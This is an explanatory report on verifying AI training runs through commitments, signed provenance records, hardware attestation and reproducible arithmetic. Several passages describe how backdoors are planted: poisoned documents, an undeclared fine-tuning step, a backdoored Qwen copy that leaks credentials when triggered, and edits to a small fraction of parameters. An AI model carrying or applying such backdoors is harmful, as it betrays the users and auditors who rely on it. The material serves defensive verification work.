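# Open standards, tools and benchmarks for verifying how AI models are trained

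## What verifying a training run means and why shared tools matter

Verifying a training run means checking, from outside, a developer's claims about how it made an AI model. The run is a computation that can use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and outsiders see almost none of it. Developers publish accounts of the data, method and computing power they used, but readers mostly have to trust those accounts. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024), a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the firm Mithril Security, Aguirre and Millet pointed out that a provider could hand over a false or partial training set and nobody would be able to tell.

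OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development* mentions several kinds of outsider with reason to care about verification: regulators who want to trace the steps that led to an accident, academics who lack industry's computing resources, and developers who want to know that their competitors are not cutting corners. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers the most demanding case, in which states agree to limit certain kinds of training and then have to find out whether the others comply. Watching a data centre does not show whether they do, because useful and criminal training runs need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical means of verification are not ready to deploy.

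### The anatomy of a training step

A model is a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training starts from initial weights, usually random ones, and repeats one operation thousands or millions of times. In each step the program takes a batch, a small portion of the training data, and measures how badly the current weights predict it. It then computes a gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the error would grow if that weight rose. A piece of code called the optimizer moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. Most optimizers also carry something over from earlier steps, such as a running average of past gradients, and this memory is the optimizer state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as a function:

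f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer state, d for the batch and i for the step number. The function f contains everything else that affects the result, including settings (hyperparameters) such as the size of each adjustment.

Verifiers can easily overlook the optimizer state, and if they do, they will wrongly accuse honest trainers. Suppose a weight is 2.000, its optimizer state is 1.0 and its gradient is 0.5. The optimizer multiplies the old state by 0.9, adds the gradient, and subtracts a hundredth of the result from the weight. The new state is 1.4 and the new weight is 1.986. A verifier who repeats the step from the same weight and batch, but assumes a state of zero, gets 1.995. *OVIG*, a protocol for checking outsourced training, therefore has the trainer keep both the weights and any optimizer state that a replay needs.

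A training run is the whole sequence of such steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during the run. Each step needs only the result of the previous step and a batch, so a verifier can repeat one step without repeating the rest. Repeating the whole run is usually impractical. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government doing so routinely would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined, and ordinary training does not give exactly the same numbers twice.

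### What an outsider may want checked

The claims fall into five groups, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

- Which data the trainer used. Choi and colleagues define this as a problem in its own right: the trainer has to convince the verifier that the final weights result from training on one particular dataset and no other.
- Which data the trainer did not use, for example pirated books, the records of patients who withdrew consent, or the questions of a test on which the model later scores well. One document found in a batch proves use. Proving absence takes an account of every batch. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as a separate matter for future research.
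- Which procedure the trainer followed: the code, the hyperparameters, the share of steps that used reinforcement learning.
- How much computing the run consumed, which Shavit treats as an indicator of what a model can do.
- Whether the released weights came from this run at all. Aguirre and Millet describe a provider who lets an auditor certify one model and then puts another into production.

A single rule can require several kinds of evidence. One rule that Shavit gives as an example would cap a model's score on a chosen test if its training included more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code. Enforcing it would take evidence about the training procedure, the computing used and the identity of the weights.

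### Hashes, commitments and proofs in a run of eight steps

Suppose a trainer makes a small language model in eight steps, with one batch per step, and claims that every batch consists of licensed newspaper articles.

The trainer first computes a hash of each batch. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Publishing the hash of batch 3 therefore commits the trainer to its contents, because if the verifier later receives an altered version, its hash will not match. A plain hash leaks a little information, since anyone who guesses the contents can check the guess by hashing it. The usual remedy is to mix a random string into the batch before hashing and show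 that string only to the verifier.

A million hashes are too many to publish conveniently, but a Merkle tree reduces them to one. With eight batches, the trainer joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process, which leaves four hashes, then two, then a single root that depends on every batch and on their order. To show that batch 3 belongs to the tree, the trainer gives the verifier the batch and three other hashes: that of batch 4, the joint hash of batches 1 and 2, and that of batches 5 to 8. The verifier hashes batch 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. For a million batches, this check needs only twenty hashes from the trainer.

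A tree fixes only what goes into its leaves, though. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) builds its tree over document identifiers, so it fixes the text only if the identifiers depend on the text.

A root alone does not identify its publisher, so the trainer signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. After signing, the trainer cannot disown the root or quietly replace it.

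All of this can be in order even if the claim is false. For example, the trainer could commit to eight batches of newspaper articles, sign the root and train on something else. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its own ledger's checks do not establish that the training took place correctly. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) make a similar point about weights in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but not whether the stated procedure produced it.

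So the verifier has to check the computation too. *OVIG* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The model's owner publishes the task, and the trainer carries it out and commits to the intermediate results. After that, a random draw decides which parts a committee will replay. In the example, the trainer commits to the weights and optimizer state before and after every step. The verifier draws three of the eight steps, reruns each from its committed starting state, and compares the result with the committed end state.

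Two properties describe how good such a check is. Completeness means that an honest trainer passes, and soundness is a bound on the chance that a false claim passes. Suppose the trainer slipped undeclared data into two of the eight steps, and that replaying a bad step always exposes it. Of the 56 ways to draw three steps from eight, 20 miss both bad ones, so the trainer escapes detection 36 per cent of the time. Drawing five steps lowers that to 11 per cent. If only one step is bad, drawing three misses it 62 per cent of the time.

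A soundness figure therefore means little unless we know how much cheating it assumes. In Liu and Sharma's theorem, the bound depends on the number k of invalid steps. Choi and colleagues use two error rates, one for rejecting honest trainers and one for accepting forgeries, and require both to be far below one half. They also acknowledge that any check that takes much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. This gap is worrying because a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

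### Checking the training and testing the model

Most of what people call AI evaluation consists of giving the finished model questions or tasks and scoring its answers. *SoK*, a survey by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues of verifiable training spread over many data owners, distinguishes this from verification. Standard tests can often measure a model's quality efficiently, while verification concerns whether the result is consistent with the computation the trainer declared. A model can do well on every test despite an undisclosed training history, or perform poorly even though its training record is flawless.

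Testing a model cannot replace evidence of how it was trained. Rizzini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient detector can find. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, observe that someone who has only the weights can hardly know what data and training scheme produced them.

Evaluating a model also depends partly on knowing how it was trained. A high test score means less if the model was trained on the test questions, and an auditor who knows the training data has a better idea of where to probe. Evaluators could use this help. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. But verifying a training run does not establish that the model is safe. *zkLLMPoT*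 (2026), which proposes a cryptographic proof for language models, warns that its certificates cover one stated property and should not be treated as a broader guarantee of safety, provenance or fitness for use.

### Standards, tools and benchmarks

Outsiders who want to check the eight-step run need three kinds of equipment.

A standard specifies what the trainer records and in what form, including which hash function to use, the order of its inputs, whether to include the optimizer state, and how to sign the record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), for example, lists dataset versions, training scripts, the software environment, hyperparameters, the type of chip, and the logs. Each claim goes into a signed statement in an existing format called in-toto. The statement is tied to the hash of the finished model so that nobody can attach it to a different one.

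A tool performs the check. With *AIBoMGen* (2026), a verifier uploads a file and the signed record of the training job, and the software reports whether the hashes match.

A benchmark here measures how often the check is right, whereas in most writing about AI the word refers to a test of models. It might consist of a few hundred training runs, some genuine and some doctored in known ways, so that anyone can count the check's false alarms and missed forgeries. If there is no proof that the check is sound, these counts are the only evidence that it works.

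A good format and working software do not make up for a missing benchmark, as the history of Proof-of-Learning illustrates. The scheme clearly defines what the trainer logs, which is checkpoints and the data used between them, and how the verifier checks the log, which is by repeating parts of the logged training. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts how other researchers later found ways to construct logs that pass with less computation than honest training.

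### The case for sharing

Verification proves little when the trainer controls the verifier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Auditing tools raise the same concern. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI systems and interviewed 35 practitioners. For-profit organisations had built three quarters of the tools that give auditors controlled access to a company's models and data, and interviewees said they distrusted what they saw through interfaces that companies controlled. Publishing the source code solves only part of this problem. Tang (2026) notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that even when an inspector's tools are open, outsiders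 may be unable to confirm that the inspector examined the system the public uses.

Comparing results across laboratories also requires shared standards. If one laboratory hashes documents as raw text and another hashes them after converting them into the numerical units a model reads, the same book gets two unrelated hashes, and no single query can establish whether either laboratory trained on it. Auditing in general similarly lacks common standards. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which 62 per cent used existing tools but only 7 per cent followed a standardised framework for the audit as a whole. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI said at a workshop in London that without a shared definition of what makes a system safe, companies and governments have no basis for holding each other to account (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*).

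Small auditors also cannot build everything themselves. The people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed, who studied deployed products from outside, often adapted tools or wrote their own, and one journalist described data-collection scripts that needed constant repair. Replaying training steps also takes costly chips and specialist engineering, so a group of five is even less likely to manage it without shared software.

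### The case against sharing

Publishing a check helps those who want to evade it. Some auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed worried about having to disclose their plans before a company would grant access, since advance notice can spoil the study. Test makers already hold material back for this reason. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps reserve sets of prompts for its AILuminate benchmark so it can rotate them.

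The strength of this objection depends on what makes a check hard to cheat. A test with fixed questions loses most of its value once the trainer has seen them, but a random replay loses very little. The trainer in the eight-step example can know every detail of the method and still not know which three steps the verifier will draw, as long as the draw is unpredictable and comes after the commitment. Publishing tolerances is riskier, because a forger can learn from them how large a discrepancy will go unnoticed. However, Proof-of-Learning's flaws came to light because outsiders could study and attack it, and the same flaws might have lasted longer in a secret check.

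The worry about timing is harder to dismiss. *takeaways from the australian ai safety forum*, a participant's notes, says policymakers face a dilemma because waiting for certainty leaves people exposed, while acting early can lock in ineffective controls. A standard written around the first version of Proof-of-Learning would have required a check that forgers could pass. One written around the protocol of Choi and colleagues would work poorly wherever the data is not fully known before training starts, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* says is the case in reinforcement learning. Signature schemes can also become outdated. In the weekly newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi relays a call from the US government and a group of large technology firms for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. That move would require changes to any standard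 that permits only one older signature scheme.

These examples are mainly reasons not to lock in a method of checking. Agreeing on what to record is a safer early step. A run can't be recorded after it has finished, but if a trainer commits to every batch and every intermediate state during the run, a better check can use that evidence years later.

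## Standards for recording and signing how a model was made

Developers can document a training run with existing formats. Most of these come from ordinary software, where firms have long needed to show which components went into a program and who built it. Each format covers one part of the process that turns training data into finished weights. Together they can form a provenance record, a structured and usually signed statement of what went into a model and who produced it.

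### Describing the data

Croissant, a format from the MLCommons consortium, describes a machine-learning dataset in a file that software can read. The file gives the dataset's name, creator and licence, lists the data files with their addresses and hashes, and describes how their records are structured. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant files automatically, so many public datasets have one.

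Anyone can download the data and check it against the hashes. But the licence and description are the publisher's own claims, and nobody has to sign them. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) groups Croissant with other standards that help people document data but do not make claims about it verifiable.

Trainers also rarely use a dataset exactly as it comes. They use software to filter it, remove duplicates and mix it with other sources. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing a routing rule in this software can alter the mixture even if the sources and the training code stay the same, so a record of the original dataset is not enough. Most preparatory steps give the same output every time, so a verifier with access to the inputs can rerun them and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using this check for those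 steps and weaker kinds of evidence for the training itself.

The trainer can then commit to the prepared data. With the Merkle tree in the eight-step example, the trainer would have to open every leaf to show that a pirated book is absent. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a tree in which each document has a fixed place that depends on its contents. To prove that the book is absent, the trainer shows that its place is empty. A secret key scrambles the places so that an answer about one document reveals nothing about the others, and each answer includes a proof that the trainer computed the place correctly. In their tests, building the tree for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking one answer took tens of microseconds.

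The method has two weaknesses. It looks for exact matches, so it misses a copy of the book with one comma changed, which has a different place in the tree. As with any commitment, the trainer may also have built the tree from data other than what the model was trained on, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge.

### Listing the components

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that nobody could list all the image generators derived from the dataset. A bill of materials is meant to prevent this by listing a product's components, so that when one turns out to be faulty, people can find the products that contain it.

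Two formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models. SPDX 3.0 added an AI profile with fields for a model's type, hyperparameters, known limitations and energy consumption, and a way to link the model to its datasets. CycloneDX has a machine-learning bill of materials with much the same content, including the model's architecture, datasets and test results.

The model's supplier normally writes the list, and neither format requires a signature. Both have fields for file hashes, which let a verifier confirm that the file they have is the one listed. The entry on how the trainer prepared the data may be a sentence of free text, which no software can check.

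A bill of materials is more useful when someone refuses models that arrive without one. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a gate that does this. The supplier states in a CycloneDX file whether the model comes with its own code, what malware scans found and which permissions the model needs. The gate checks the evidence for these claims and admits the model, blocks it, or quarantines it until a person has reviewed it. This position paper reports no results, so it is unknown how often the gate would stop harmless models.

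### Recording the build steps

Software engineers call the process that turns source code into a finished program a build. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare an AI model's training run to a build, its training code to source code, and its data to some of a program's dependencies.

In-toto provides a common format for recording the steps that produced a model. An in-toto statement identifies an output by its hash, gives the type of claim and contains the claim itself. A signed statement is called an attestation. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies that a claim about a build should include the inputs, parameters, platform and time. It also grades builds by how their records are produced. The lowest level requires only that a record exist. The next requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the record, and the third also requires the platform to keep the signing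 key inaccessible to the jobs it runs.

SLSA's main protection is this separation between whoever starts a job and the platform that signs the record of it. A small firm that trains on rented machines could benefit, because the cloud provider would sign the record. A developer with its own data centre gains much less, because the same company starts the job and runs the platform.

In-toto can also express rules about the order of steps. A project's owner publishes a layout, which lists the required steps and the key that must sign each one. The layout can require the output hash of one step to match the input hash of the next. If someone alters the weights between pre-training and fine-tuning, the two hashes differ and the check fails.

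Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither framework can represent how AI models descend from one another, because a model can have several parents, made by different organisations in processes that nobody can repeat exactly. Their objection about several parents seems too strong, because an in-toto statement can list any number of inputs. The lack of repeatability is a more serious problem, because an outsider who doubts the record of a software build can often rebuild the program and compare hashes, but cannot check ordinary training this way.

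So the verifier depends on whoever signed. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model with valid attestations. Something similar happened in ordinary software in early 2026, when attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, through its own release pipeline. The release had valid signatures because the legitimate build system had produced it. Insiders can also interfere with training directly. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for doing so.

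Adoption of these standards in AI is low. Sun and Evans (2026), two security specialists at Dell, write in the abstract of a conference talk that AI models remain outside SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials. They give no figures, but they have relevant experience because they built a pipeline that combines several of these standards. They report that it can detect stages that lack verification or run in the wrong order.

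### Signing the finished weights

People who download a model want to know that they have the file its publisher released. Researchers once found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which thieves could have used to upload models under other people's names. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a recent demonstration in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The altered model, running inside a coding tool, disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared.

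*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a separate signature file containing a manifest that lists all the model's files with their hashes. One signature covers the whole manifest, so verification fails if someone swaps the settings file, even if the weights are unchanged. The publisher can sign with a company certificate, a certificate it issued to itself, a bare key, or Sigstore.

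Sigstore lets publishers sign without having to look after a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an account at a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and the software creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the account. The publisher signs with the private key, which is not needed again, and the software records the signature in Rekor, a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from.

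The log makes signatures public, so a publisher can discover that a thief has used a stolen account to sign a malicious model, though the log cannot prevent the signing. The thief also cannot show one version to a chosen victim and another to everyone else without leaving a trace. This only helps if publishers watch the log.

The time needed to sign a model is not much of an obstacle. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured signing times for large open models and found that nearly all the time went into hashing. Llama-3.1-405B, whose files came to about 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, of which signing and logging took 0.6 seconds. A small model took less than two seconds.

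Convenience has mattered more for adoption. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign models with keys they manage themselves, but fewer than 2 per cent of its models carry such signatures. The main index of Python packages dropped a similar option after few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

OMS has had more success where the hosting platform signs the models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs models automatically during upload. In guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's signature before testing its behaviour and to record an unsigned model as an open risk.

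OMS does not yet cover how a model was trained. Its manifest has an optional section for extra information, and Maruseac and colleagues hope to add fields including training data sources and hardware. If these fields are added, they will contain whatever the signer enters, whether or not it is accurate.

### One signed manifest and three ways to tamper

Suppose the trainer in the eight-step example publishes its newspaper model as a folder of four files. The signed manifest lists each file and its hash. The hashes shown here are made up and shortened.

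| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | the model's weights | 7c1e… |
| config.json | the model's architecture | 09b4… |
| tokenizer.json | rules for converting text into numerical units | e2d7… |
| record.json | the trainer's account of the run | 51fa… |

In record.json, the trainer declares eight training steps on licensed newspaper articles and gives the Merkle root of the eight batches, the hash of the training script and the hyperparameters. A verifier hashes the four files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature with the trainer's public key.

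In the first case, someone at the site that hosts the model changes the weights after the trainer has signed them. The file's hash is no longer 7c1e…, so the check fails. Help Net Security reports an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. Checking the signature would reveal a change to even one parameter.

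The attacker can get around this in two ways. One is to make a new manifest and sign it with another key. The new signature is valid but belongs to someone else, so the verifier has to know in advance whose signature to expect. The OMS command for checking a Sigstore signature therefore requires the signer's identity. The other way is to remove the signature, which works as long as most models are unsigned and people are used to that.

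Now suppose the hosting site is honest, but the trainer has put pirated books into batches 3 and 6 and writes "licensed newspaper articles" in record.json. The trainer hashes the four files and signs. Every hash matches and the signature is valid, so the verifier's software reports success. If the Merkle root covers the real batches, an auditor who sees batch 3 will find the books, and the signed description will be evidence against the trainer. If the trainer computed the root from newspaper articles instead, the folder contains no trace of the books.

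The undeclared fine-tuning step works in much the same way. After step 8, the trainer runs two more steps on examples that plant a backdoor, saves the new weights and only then makes the manifest. The hash 7c1e… belongs to the altered weights, record.json still shows eight steps, and the check succeeds. If an independent platform had signed the weights' hash straight after step 8, as an in-toto layout could require, the released weights would not match that hash. A verifier who replayed step 8 from a committed checkpoint would find the same mismatch.

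The signature therefore lets users detect an outsider's changes to the model, but not either of the trainer's two lies. It shows who vouched for a file, not that the training described in it took place. The signer may not be the trainer, either. One of NVIDIA's example signed models is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A valid signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published the files, but adds no evidence for Meta's account of the training.

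Anyone who checks a signature also has to trust some key, chip or organisation, which is called the root of trust. NVIDIA's instructions, for example, tell users to fetch the certificate from the same online service that supplies the model. First-time users have to assume that the service is honest and that nobody has broken into it.

### Chaining the records and publishing them

The formats described so far produce separate records. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes linking them in a chain. A signed record of the training data contains the Merkle root of all the documents. The record of the weights contains the hash of the data record, and further records cover compressed versions of the model, its deployment and each answer it gives. A verifier could start from one answer and follow the hashes back to the training data.

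The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Sharif submitted it as an individual, and it has no standing as a standard. The label "Standards Track" on its first page refers to the status he intends for it. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, was set to expire on 2 October 2026, so the draft has lapsed unless a newer version has replaced it.

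Sharif's design shows how little evidence a chain of hashes adds that the statements in it are true. The data record has a field called "all_licensed", which the provider sets to true. The link between data and weights is a hash that the provider copies into the second record, and nothing in the design ties that link to a computation. Sharif acknowledges that a thief with the provider's top key could forge the whole chain.

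SCITT, a project of an IETF working group, also addresses where to publish such records. It defines how a supplier registers a signed statement in a public log and receives a receipt proving that the entry is there. The approach resembles Sigstore's, but SCITT prescribes one signature format. In May 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues chose not to use it because its developers still described it as unsuitable for production. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, has since listed it among the building blocks of TRACE, a format for evidence about AI systems as they run.

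If a trainer has to register its data commitment in a log before the run begins, it can't replace it with a more flattering one after being sued, and a regulator and a customer who both check the log will see the same entry.

### What hardware attestation adds

All these records come from people or from software they control. Hardware attestation moves part of the recording to the chip. Some processors hold a private key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. When protected software starts, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement. A verifier sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the measurement, so the owner can't reuse an old answer. The verifier traces the signature back to the chip's manufacturer and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects.

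RATS, the IETF's work on remote attestation, provides a common structure in which one party produces the evidence, another appraises it, and a third relies on the result. A regulator could therefore leave the technical appraisal to a specialist. Sun and Evans use RATS to attest the machines in the Dell pipeline, and SLSA and Sigstore for the files.

In the newspaper example, the verifier could require an approved training program that hashes each batch as it reads it and hashes the weights at the end. The processor attests that this program ran, and the program signs the hashes. The program computes the Merkle root from the data it read, so the trainer cannot commit to newspaper articles while training on books. If the trainer ran two extra steps outside the program, the released weights would not match the signed hash. The signed hashes would not settle the legal question of whether the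 newspapers had licensed their articles. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention protected hardware as one way to make data commitments trustworthy and leave its development to future work.

The arrangement still depends on the approved program doing what its reviewers think it does, because a measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe. It also depends on the manufacturer being honest and competent, and on covering every machine that takes part in the run, since work could otherwise pass through an uncovered one. Cesarano and Monperrus judge that hardware attestation does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

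Above all, the key has to stay inside the chip, because signatures made with an extracted key look the same as genuine ones. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes physical attacks on confidential-computing chips as real and documented. The assumption that the key stays inside is weaker for training than for most other uses. A bank that rents a protected server worries about intruders and dishonest staff at the cloud provider, but a verifier of a training run may be dealing with a developer that owns the chips, keeps them in its own building and can spend months attacking them with good equipment.

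### What a conformance suite proves

A standard built on this hardware needs software that follows it correctly, and a conformance suite is a set of test cases that checks whether it does. OPAQUE published one in September 2026 with its Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that has not yet reached version 1.0. The specification controls who can decrypt a finished model and does not cover training, but its test suite has a limit that training standards would share.

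The aim is to let a developer give a customer encrypted weights while controlling which software may use them. The manifest identifies the weights and lists approved software measurements. When the customer's server requests the decryption key, a key broker sends it a random challenge. The server returns signed evidence from its processor and, if the policy requires it, from its GPU. The broker checks the certificates, the measurement and whether the evidence is fresh. If these checks pass, it encrypts the key so that only this server can read it.

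Imran Siddique, an executive at OPAQUE, demonstrated the public example in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. He submitted an approved measurement, and the broker released a key. He then submitted a different measurement, as if someone had modified the serving software, and the broker denied the request because the measurement was not on the approved list. Neither test used protected hardware, the evidence was synthetic, and the key was a placeholder.

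The conformance suite has 91 cases at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), which cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model is running, and models derived from other models. All 91 passed, but they test the protocol's logic with synthetic certificates instead of a chip manufacturer's, and they skip all cryptographic checks of the GPU.

A pass shows that the code refuses a key when the measurement is wrong, which is useful because programmers make mistakes in such places. It does not show that a particular server is secure, which takes a separate test on the machine that will run the model. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. A pass also does not show that the specification is clear enough for others to implement, because the suite ran against OPAQUE's own reference code. Siddique calls it a self-test and not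 independent certification.

The synthetic certificates are a sensible choice because they let anyone run the tests on an ordinary laptop. But this kind of testing leaves open whether the evidence describes anything real. To test whether software accepts correct evidence, the suite has to supply evidence that is correct in form but describes no real machine, and the software should accept it. A suite for training records would likewise include complete, properly signed records of runs that never took place, and software that conformed to the standard would have to accept them.

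## Making training repeatable so that outsiders can check it

A verifier can tell the record of a real run from an invented one by repeating part of the computation. But two honest people who follow the same recipe on different machines usually end up with slightly different weights, even with fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers publish both data and code. If the verifier's weights differ from the published ones in the seventh digit, the hardware may have caused the difference, or the trainer may have changed something. The verifier can allow a margin of error, within which a forger can hide changes, or the trainer can make the run exactly repeatable.

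### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so there is no way to store 99,999,999 and the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. The order of additions then affects the result:

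(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the first line, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1. In the second, adding 1 to −100,000,000 gives −99,999,999, which rounds back to −100,000,000, so the 1 is lost. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the numbers differently can change the sum.

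Training consists largely of long sums. GPUs, the chips that do most of this work, split each sum among thousands of parallel units, and the split depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. In some programs, each unit adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change between two runs on the same machine. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes some less visible causes of variation. NVIDIA's cuBLAS, a closed library for multiplying matrices, uses different methods for matrices of different sizes. Updating the chip's driver can also change the resulting bits, even if the training code stays the same.

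The differences between chips can become large. For *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an AMD chip and on an NVIDIA chip, with the same starting weights and batches. They used 4-bit numbers, which reduce computation but are very imprecise. With the manufacturers' standard software, the two runs' training errors differed from the first step onward. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75 per cent on web text and 1.19 per cent on source code, and the largest was 20 per cent.

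Rounding also depends on how a chip combines multiplication with addition. Chips constantly multiply two numbers and add a third, either with one instruction that rounds once at the end (a fused multiply-add) or with separate instructions that round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. Rounding once gives 0.0001, but rounding after each step gives 0, because the product 1.0201 first becomes 1.02. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, choose between these methods differently for different chips.

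Chips also differ in how they handle subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the format can store them only with fewer digits. Calculating with them is slow. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, but NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.

Random numbers cause bigger discrepancies. Trainers use them to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A program generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed normally gives the same sequence. However, an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each have their own generator, so one seed gives three different sequences. The order of the data can also depend on the size of the cluster. The usual software divides documents among the GPUs before it forms batches, so moving from 32 GPUs to 48 changes the batches.

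### Repeating a run on the same machine

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives exactly the same bits on different hardware, such as a data-centre GPU and a laptop.

PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, has a deterministic mode. It replaces operations whose order varies and stops with an error if it has no replacement. Yang and colleagues point out that this mode guarantees repeatable results only within one release of PyTorch on one platform.

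That may be enough for a regulator who can rent the same chips and install the same software. It is less useful to a volunteer with a laptop, or to someone investigating an accident five years later, when the chips may no longer be sold and the old driver software may be hard to find.

AOSSIE's open-source project *OpenVerifiableLLM* relies on this kind of determinism. The trainer saves snapshots that contain the weights, the optimizer state, the random number generator state and the position in the data. A verifier replays the segment between two snapshots and compares hashes. AOSSIE promises an exact match only on a single GPU with identical hardware and software. On other machines, the verifier has to accept differences within a stated tolerance.

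AOSSIE's developers found that PyTorch's usual file format contains timestamps, so saving the same weights twice gives two files with different hashes. They therefore hash the weights themselves instead of the file. Their test suite includes deliberately damaged runs, all of which must fail. One test corrupts a file so slightly that the training error changes by about 0.00000001. On a graph of the error, that change would look the same as rounding, but the hash changes completely. AOSSIE has not yet published a release, and it warns that a determined forger could construct a series of snapshots that passes spot checks.

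An earlier proposal, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2024), aims to make different GPUs produce the same numbers. The trainer calculates with more digits than necessary and rounds the intermediate results. Two GPUs then usually arrive at the same number, because they differ only in digits that the rounding removes. The exceptions are values close to a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the verifier rounds them the same way. The method requires extra precision and a record that grows with the length of the run.

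### How OPEN-1B gets the same bits on different chips

OPEN-1B, a language model released in September 2026, avoids the need for such a record by prescribing how the arithmetic is done. The paper *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model with RepOps, a library of reproducible operations from its developer, Gensyn. Gensyn has a commercial interest in the idea, as Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* lists auditable AI models as part of the company's business.

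RepOps adds the terms of each sum in the same order on every chip, even when another order would be faster. It never fuses a multiplication with an addition. It turns subnormal numbers into zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs already do so. Its random number generator calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the 500th number is the same however many units share the work. According to Gensyn's *Introducing REE*, RepOps also uses correctly rounded versions of key mathematical functions.

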